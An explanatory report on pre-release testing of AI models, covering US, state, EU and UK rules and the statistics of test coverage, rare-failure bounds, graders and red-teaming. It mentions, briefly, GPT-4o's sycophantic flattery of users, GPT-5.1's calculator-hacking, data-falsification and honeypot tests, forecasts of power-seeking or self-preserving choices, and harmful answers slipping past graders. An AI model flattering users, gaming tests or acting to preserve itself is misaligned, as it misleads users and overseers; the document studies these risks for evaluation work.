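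OpenAI appears to have asked for firmer rules since then. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests in September. A gate, as the word is normally used, could stop a release, which the June blueprint would not allow CAISI to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately proposed an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would enforce compliance by controlling access to advanced models and markets.

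### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a system that relies on published commitments and licensed private verifiers. Large developers would have to write, follow and publish a framework in which they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and explain how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. An under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on what these frameworks must contain, how independent verification organisations are licensed, and which changes to a model count as substantial. The rule on changes could matter most for successor models, because it could determine when an update needs fresh scrutiny.

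LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have gone further by requiring approval before a model reached the market. The Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and long experience in national security research, would have been responsible for that approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

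Some states already have laws in force. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before releasing a powerful new model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, explain the decision to release and disclose whether third parties took part in testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, which described the law when it was still a bill. This part of the law requires only disclosure, so a developer that gave outsiders no time to test the model could comply by saying so.

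New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, but according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states whose law requires third-party audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. This would explain why none of the three laws has done much to lengthen testing.

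Even these laws may not last. In June Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper noted that the draft defined "development" as everything a developer does before deployment. That would seem to include testing before release. Khan raised a related worry about OpenAI's blueprint, which would also replace state law. Congress can cancel a state law at once, but federal testing methods may take years to build, which could leave no working rule in the meantime.

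### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models, while California mostly requires them to report on their testing. The EU requirement applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them fail, and reduce the serious risks they find.

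The 20 business days come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act. Under Appendix 3.4 of the code, at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. A company that signs must also set its own criteria in advance for how much risk it will accept, and check the model against them before going ahead.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can fine a developer that breaks them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Giving an outside tester three days, as OpenAI gave Apollo for GPT-6 Astra, does not by itself break the Act, because the developer can argue that its evaluations as a whole were adequate. Developers also don't need the Commission's approval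 before releasing a model.

Britain's AISI is a well-equipped public tester, but no law requires developers to use it. Developers can choose which models AISI sees before launch, and Anthropic was free to release Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests.

### A period, a standard or neither

| Scheme | Legal force | Time for testing | Standard for the model | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and August framework | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | None published | No stated consequence |
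| September accord | Voluntary | None reported | None reported | No reported consequence |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal: voluntary, later compulsory | Up to 30 days at first | A pass in the body's tests, later | No US release, once compulsory |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal: compulsory | "Sufficient" for the evaluator | No significant risk of catastrophic harm | Options include fines and a ban on further releases |
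| OpenAI's June blueprint | Proposal: compulsory | Until CAISI's deadline | "Severe risk", undefined | CAISI cannot block release |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding, code voluntary | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Risk criteria that the developer sets | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | None; the developer must report | Penalties for breaking the reporting rules |

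Only the EU code sets a minimum number of days. The American order, the first stage of Hassabis's plan and OpenAI's blueprint set maximums, which protect developers from long delays but do not guarantee testers any time. A government that wanted more testing could still receive a model on the second-last of the order's 30 days.

Anthropic's standard of "sufficient" time is more flexible than a fixed number of days, which would not suit both rerunning an existing test, which might take three days, and an experiment with viruses, which might take a month or more. But a developer cannot know in advance what will count as sufficient, and a regulator would probably have to decide after a dispute. A fixed minimum such as the EU's is easier to check, but a developer could meet it by running an immature test for 20 days and learn little.

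The standards have a different weakness. Nearly all of them leave someone else to set the actual level. Hassabis leaves it to his standards body, and Anthropic leaves it to an evaluator's judgement of what risk is "significant". Under the EU code, the developer decides. The NSA's classified benchmark does have a threshold, but it is used to select models for government review, so crossing it doesn't mean that a model has failed one.

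None of the published schemes sets a maximum failure rate for a particular version of a model, with its safeguards, in a particular use. A developer could comply with any of them, and even pass the tests in the later stage of Hassabis's scheme, without making such a specific claim about its model. California's SB 53 and the September accord set neither a testing period nor a standard for the model to meet. SB 53 does at least give the public the developer's own account of its tests, which readers can use to try to judge whether the testing was enough.

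## When do the tests cover enough?

A system card lists the tests a developer ran, but it is harder for readers to see what those tests left out. Coverage is what the tests reached divided by everything they should have reached. Testers can count the first, but the second depends on what they decide to include, and people disagree about that.

*Coverage, Not Averages* (2026), a paper about testing search systems, shows that accurate coverage figures for the same test set can differ widely depending on how coverage is measured. It examined NFCorpus, a standard set of medical search queries. In that collection, 51% of the topic clusters had at least one query, but only 11% of the documents were in clusters with five or more, the number the paper treats as enough for a reliable result.

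### Why code coverage doesn't carry over

For ordinary software, engineers can agree on a basic measure of how much the tests cover. A program has a fixed number of statements, and a tool can record which of them ran during testing. If 900 of 1,000 statements ran, statement coverage is 90%, and engineers can look up the 100 that are untested. Even full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a statement can work for one input and fail for another.

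A language model also runs on code, but the code does much the same calculations for every prompt, so one harmless question could execute nearly all of it. The model's response to a dangerous request depends on its weights, and engineers can't point to a line that contains the rule for refusing.

Some researchers have tried counting neurons, the small computing units in a network, instead of statements. In the simplest version, a neuron counts as covered once its output passes a set threshold. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several such measures on language models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. A good measure should rise more when testers add inputs that make the model fail than when they add noise, but the difference was only 0.32%. The measures worked better for judging whether a test set was varied. Most of these models are old and small, so the results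 may not hold for current ones. Outside testers also usually can't see the neurons of a closed model.

Useless tests can also raise neuron counts. *RACC* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant, harmless prompts to two safety test sets raised a neuron-level measure by about 22% and 43%. The paper's own measure, which tracks how widely the prompts set off a model's safety responses, rose by less than 1% on the first set. This measure is an improvement, but it would probably miss dangers that the model doesn't react to.

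*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) found no widely accepted standard for when AI agents, which act through tools over many steps, have been tested enough. The paper suggests counting such things as patterns of tool use, memory states and effects on the outside world. For now, developers mostly rely on their own judgement for each project.

### Hazards, abilities, uses and conditions

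Most safety tests start from a list of hazards. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks defined in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks already understood, and only two had designs that could reveal entirely unforeseen risks. Of the 210 benchmarks, only 72 included documentation of their blind spots.

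A developer can test every hazard on a list and still miss a harm that isn't on it. Using more powerful attackers doesn't solve this. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, notes that an automated red-teamer working from a fixed list misses unlisted harms just as a human one does. Coverage of the listed hazards can also be uneven. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) divides the risks of agents into ten categories and rates benchmark coverage as high for privacy and for risks from interactions between agents, but low for risks involving the agent's environment.

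A list of abilities is broader than a list of harms, because one ability can lead to many harms. The EU's Code of Practice lists both abilities and tendencies. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into the code's categories. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

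Those zeros apply only to the six public benchmarks. Developers have other tests. OpenAI, for example, rates its models on AI self-improvement. But even tests that covered every ability would not show what a model is inclined to do with its abilities, so OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra the honeypot test.

Testers who count real uses don't have to predict hazards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that coverage then depends mainly on how many conversations testers sample and how well they audit them. The conversations still have to be representative, and the study's ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. Very rare failures and uses of new abilities are likely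 to be missing too.

The same request can be safe or unsafe depending on conditions such as the language, the available tools, the length of the conversation and the safeguards. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts brought out harms in a current open-weight model that English benchmarks missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risks that testing covers can also depend on who is on the red team, what instructions they get and which tools the model can access. The report warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

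Before OpenAI released o3-mini, an outside team set itself a coverage target for testing the model. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) crossed 14 safety categories with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, giving 420 combinations. They sent the model 24 prompts for each combination, 10,080 in total. By their own definition they reached 100% coverage, and they confirmed 87 unsafe answers.

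But language was not one of their factors. *ASTRAL* (2025), the paper that introduced their testing tool, notes that a model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another, and suggests that language could be added. The date of the prompts may matter too. In the set that drew on news from January 2025, 29 of the 55 unsafe answers were about controversial topics and politics, compared with 2 of 15 in a smaller set that the same version of the tool had written in November.

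The safeguards made the result even harder to interpret. About 4,500 prompts produced a policy-violation error, apparently because a filter stopped them before they reached the model. The team counted these as safe because it couldn't turn the filter off. The unsafe rate was 87 in 10,080 (0.9%) for the model and filter together, and 87 in about 5,600 (1.6%) for the model alone. The team didn't know whether the public version would have the same filter, so it couldn't tell which rate would apply to users.

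### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can know about a hazard and still have no test for it. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

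OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. Results were generally good on the company's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and in A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research had not yet become part of the release process.

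Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Running the same tests for another month would probably not have changed the results, because none of them measured the fault. The experts came closest to catching it because they could notice problems they hadn't been asked to look for.

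OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would consider blocking a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence was people's impressions. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests check for a known fault, whereas hands-on testing and early trials might also reveal unknown ones. These checks did not catch everything, since GPT-5.1 later reached users with its calculator-hacking behavior.

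The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, partly because a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

### Testing combinations

Conditions of use can also cause failures in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose that testers have 20 hazards, ten languages, four tool setups, three system prompts and five conversation lengths. Multiplying these gives 12,000 combinations. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the testers might run each combination 100 times, for a total of 1.2 million runs. (The right number of runs depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out.)

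They can save most of this work with a *covering array*, a set of cases chosen so that every pair of values appears together at least once. Each case has one value from each of the five factors, so it covers ten pairs at the same time. There are 200 pairs of a hazard and a language, and a case can include only one of them, so the array needs at least 200 cases. The same reasoning gives the minimum for larger groups of factors:

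| What the cases include | Minimum number of cases | Runs at 100 per case |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 200 | 20,000 |
| Every combination of three | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Every combination of four | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Every combination of all five | 12,000 | 1,200,000 |

Apollo Research completed 30,000 runs in its three days with GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, testing every pair would take two days and testing every combination would take 120 days.

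Testing pairs of factors is often a good compromise in conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, explains that one or two factors cause most software failures and that combinations of three or more cause progressively fewer. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, researchers have never found a failure that needed more than six factors. NIST still warns that testing pairs is not enough, and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance.

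Testing every pair of factors can miss a failure that depends on three. For example, a model might give dangerous help with one hazard only when the user writes in Swahili and the model has a web browser. An array of 200 cases includes that hazard in Swahili exactly once, with one of the four tool setups, so testers have about a one in four chance of finding the failure.

AI models may also fail in less orderly ways than conventional software. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. They distorted the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in another five, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. They tried each distortion separately, then all 400 combinations of a picture distortion and a question distortion. Two small Qwen models answered many of the questions correctly under every separate distortion, but got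 26–29% of those questions wrong under at least one combination. About 90% of the failures happened again when the researchers repeated the test, so random variation explains few of them.

The average score would have hidden the problem, since fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed. A set of 25 tests that covered every pair of settings found only 53–57% of the affected questions. Starting with the strongest distortions found 65–68% with the same number of tests, and starting with the combinations that had made other models fail found about 80%. The failures were wrong answers about pictures, so the percentages may not apply to safety failures in large language models. Still, the results suggest that testers with a limited budget should first test where earlier models failed.

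Adding more factors, or dividing them more finely, makes any test set look less complete. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) showed this in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using wearable sensors that recognise people's movements. They counted 14 situations when they defined each by activity alone, and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer definition, about 95% of expected use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. Testers of language models must also decide how finely to divide conditions, such as whether to treat "Spanish" as one condition or twenty dialects.

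### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how much they have missed without listing every possible failure. Ecologists surveying insects in a rainforest have a similar problem. If many of the species they have found appeared only once, there are probably many more to discover. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to software testing, with types of program behaviour in place of species.

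The basic tool is the *Good-Turing estimate*. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and gave Alan Turing most of the credit. Turing had developed it while working to break the Enigma code, and according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), he had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good forgot the details. The rule itself is short:

chance that the next case shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ cases examined

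If auditors read 10,000 conversations and find 12 types of failure that each appear exactly once, the chance that the next conversation shows a new type is about 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%. This estimate comes from treating each of the 10,000 conversations in turn as the next one. A conversation would show a new type of failure only if that type appeared in none of the others, which is true of 12 conversations.

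This figure measures coverage as a share of conversations. Coverage can also be measured as the share of failure types that the auditors have found. Suppose they found 30 types, including the 12 seen once and six seen twice. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of undiscovered types by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice, which gives 144 ÷ 12, or 12 more types. By that estimate, the auditors would have found about 71% of all types (30 of 42), even though 99.88% of further conversations would show no new type.

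Böhme found a similar gap when he tested a real program, an image library, with random inputs. After 12 hours, he estimated that the tests had found 78% of the code paths they could reach, but the chance that the next input would find a new one was only about seven in a million.

The Good-Turing estimate requires auditors to draw their conversations at random from the same mix of uses that the model will have after release, and that mix must stay roughly the same. New tools could change it, and so could attackers who learn from their failed attempts. The auditors must also notice every failure and sort failures into types consistently. If auditors of the GPT-4o update had not thought of flattery as a failure, they would have recorded none, and the estimate would have left it out. Splitting flattery into several narrower types could instead raise the estimate, because more types might be seen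 only once.

Even when the assumptions hold, 0.12% is only a best estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formal limit on the method's error, which works out to about five percentage points for 10,000 conversations at 95% confidence. The actual error is probably much smaller, but auditors relying on this limit alone could claim only that the chance of a new type is below roughly 5%.

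A developer could keep auditing until the estimated chance that a conversation will reveal a new type of failure falls below a limit set in advance. The right limit depends partly on how many people will use the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, a 0.12% chance would mean about 600,000 conversations a week with a type of failure that the auditors had never seen. That might be tolerable if the new failures were mostly odd formatting or clumsy jokes. But the estimate does not distinguish them from help with a biological weapon, so developers still need to test directly for the most severe hazards, however rarely they would appear in a random sample.

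## How many clean tests show that a failure is rare?

Testers who look for a severe failure thousands of times and never see it can work out how common it could still be, but they can't conclude that it never happens. The answer depends mainly on the number of *clean* tests, meaning tests in which the model did not fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that one randomly chosen conversation is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% *confidence bound* is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

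(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, testers would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes its use in medicine, where a small trial may miss a rare side effect.

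Multiplying the bound by the number of conversations per day gives the number of daily failures that the test results can't rule out. The table assumes a billion conversations a day and tests randomly sampled from them.

| Clean tests | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
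| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The true failure rate could be far lower, or zero. But a single failure among the 30 million tests would weaken the bound to about 1 in 6.3 million. Testers would then need about 47 million tests in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 10 million.

Most safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A clean result on the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, one of the best-known sets, gives a bound of only 1 in 174.

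Testers can run fewer tests if they know which requests are dangerous. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the model can give such help only in those conversations. After 3,000 clean tests on these requests, testers can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, and therefore in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations overall. This shortcut fails if some innocent-looking request can also trigger the failure. Testers with a separate test set for each of 20 hazards need about twice as many tests per hazard to be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once.

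### Why testing alone was not enough for aircraft

Engineers have faced this problem for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for airliners, that a critical system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure.

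They calculated that when an assessor has watched software run for some time without failing, and has no other information, there is an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again before its first failure. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must therefore first see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

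Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the common faults first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered other grounds for confidence: a good record with similar products, a simple design, mathematical proof, or backup versions written by separate teams. Each helps somewhat, but similarity between programs is hard to measure, a proof applies to a formal description that may not match the real world, and separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If an assessor will test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without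 failure, they must almost believe that before testing begins. Combining several kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as one failure in a billion hours.

They more practically suggested designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely so heavily on the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer can similarly put a filter around a model. If each fails once in 10,000 dangerous requests and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same request once in 100 million, and 30,000 clean tests of each would be enough to support those figures. But a strangely worded request might well get past both, just as difficult inputs made separately written programs fail together.

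One advantage language models have over aircraft is that developers can run many copies cheaply. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports evaluations with a million runs on templates for school mathematics problems. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to one template 0.0254% of the time, and some combinations of model and template produced no errors. A computer can check such answers almost for free, but judging whether a model gave dangerous help in a long conversation is slower and less certain.

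### Tests that don't resemble real use

Like the Good-Turing estimate, the rule of three applies only to the mix of conversations that testers sampled. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On one similarity measure, the benchmark prompts scored 0.19 with one another but only 0.055 with the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, however, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

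Tests that cover the right topics can still miss failures, because a small change of wording can make a harmful answer far more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that the open model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time for one of its rewordings. Testers who used only the original wording would almost certainly have called the model safe on that question.

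### Tests that are not independent

Thirty thousand prompts may provide much less information than 30,000 independent ones would. Suppose testers write 1,200 templates and make 25 variants of each. If answers to variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 30,000 prompts then provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900.

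Repeated runs of one task can bound the failure rate only for that task. Apollo Research's 20,000 control runs with GPT-6 Astra, in which the model falsified no data, imply an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on how often it falsifies data in that simulated research task. Published results of zero failures can be hard to compare because some count runs of one task and others count tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result of the first kind and an Anthropic result of the second, with 30 attempts at each task. A "0%" reported without counts may also be rounded.

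How much a run of clean tests shows about the failure rate depends on whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe ordinary safety-critical software by two numbers, its failure rate and the chance that a test fails if the previous one did. These are equal if the tests are independent, but if the second is higher, failures and successes both come in clusters. In the most extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a system that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing any number of tests.

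They then calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify after a series of clean tests. With independent tests, confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 rose towards certainty. But when the assessor gave just a 5% probability to the results being positively correlated, confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. This happened because easy tests, or a checker that missed failures, became a more likely explanation for a very long run of successes than a good system.

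In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), 100,000 clean tests supported 99% confidence in a failure rate below about 1 in 21,000 if the tests were independent, but the bound could be as weak as 1 in 10 if their independence was in doubt. This loss of confidence disappears if the software might be completely free of faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but hardly for a large language model.

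These are worst cases, and testers can often do better by ruling out the pessimistic explanations for a clean result. An ordinary chatbot starts each new conversation from the same state, so one answer need not affect the next. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cautions that runs may depend on one another if the reset is incomplete, as could happen with an agent that keeps files or memories. Testers can also check that their tests can catch a failure. Kaur recommends first trying them on a model known to have the dangerous ability. SecureBio got a similar check by chance when the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra failed SecureBio's DNA-screening test, which made the later clean result more convincing. Salako and Zhao likewise found that a few early failures can eventually lead to more confidence than no failures would, although each one greatly increases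 the number of clean tests needed afterwards.

### Imperfect graders and changing models

With millions of tests, another model usually decides whether each answer was a failure. If this grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it misses one type of failure entirely, the tests put no bound on that type. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that a grader would not recognise.

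Graders can also raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would flag 30,000 in a clean set of 30 million, and people would have to read them to confirm that none was a real failure. The number of failures also depends on how testers define failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish.

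The model must also stay the same throughout the tests. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one than it removed. To be confident that the repaired software is at least as reliable as before, testers have to run it for a long time again. If a developer retrains a model after 20 million clean conversations, testers can't add 10 million more and claim 30 million, although the old results may still be a reason to expect the retrained model to do well.

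### Attackers don't choose at random

An average failure rate is useful for predicting accidents but of little use for predicting attacks, because an attacker keeps changing the request until one version works and can then reuse it. A model might fail in one of every 10 million ordinary conversations and still fail nearly every time for someone who knows the right prompt.

Asking a model the same harmful question many times can be enough to get a harmful reply, without a jailbreak. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful reply. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal random variation, 74% got at least one. Someone using this method would still need a way to recognise a useful answer.

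More red-teaming helps, but testers have to count it differently. Kaur argues that an expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the results of the last, has run one trial, not 100. For a second trial, a different person or program would have to start again without any information from the first.

The value of a failed attack also depends on how well the attackers can tell safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's example, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so if it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence when the choice is between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and half that. But if the team broke 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed attacks would provide less evidence than one did before. Developers often report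 how many attacks succeeded, but seldom how the same attackers did against a model already known to be unsafe.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

However, clean tests contain more information than a count of failures. Two prompts may both have produced harmless answers in testing, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that running each prompt only once put about 7.5% of prompts in the wrong category for Llama 3.1 8B. If testers measure these probabilities, they may be able to predict a failure before seeing one.

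Jones, Tong and colleagues, working mostly at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and track how the highest probability rises as they sample more prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use for floods, gives some reason to expect such a pattern. To make a forecast, the researchers fit a line to the ten worst prompts and extend it.

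The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

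Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can read directly from the model's internal probabilities, but a real harmful answer could take many forms. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would work in more than half of attempts. The researchers also forecast the probability that some system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, with an average error of 0.05. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, so the model might act differently in realistic work.

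The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, far short of the millionfold jump from 1,000 prompts to a billion conversations. They also assumed that future prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, so the method doesn't solve the problem of attackers who adapt, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Because the line is based on ten prompts, a slightly different sample can move it a long way.

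Angell and colleagues later found a way to measure the hidden probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version and then correct for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version than from the real one counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct testing needs. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have, and the experiments used fairly small models that answered single questions without a separate reasoning stage.

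*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the chance of rare, extreme behavior from a model's answers alone. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, searches for similar prompts that do even worse, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst thousandth. As few as 200 tests were enough to estimate the chance of an extremely long answer, including from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But overlong answers mainly waste computing power, and a program assembled the test prompts from fragments of text. The researchers say the results are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate failure rates in real use.

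### What an extra week or month buys

Apollo managed 10,000 runs a day with GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, testers can show in under an hour that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100, so extra weeks are better spent on checking the grader or finding more realistic prompts. After three clean days, the upper bound on the rate of one well-defined failure is 1 in 10,000. An extra week lowers it to about 1 in 33,000 and an extra month to 1 in 110,000, if the runs are independent. Reaching 1 in 10 million would take more than eight years. A developer with enough computing power could run 30 million short conversations much sooner, but it would still have to grade them and show that they resembled real use.

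If the main problem is correlated tests or a poor grader, another month of the same tests may add almost nothing, while new prompts from an independent team could add a lot, even in a week. If one serious attack campaign takes a week, an extra week allows one more trial and an extra month about four. If the developer changes the model at the end of that month, the count of tests run on the new version itself starts again from zero.

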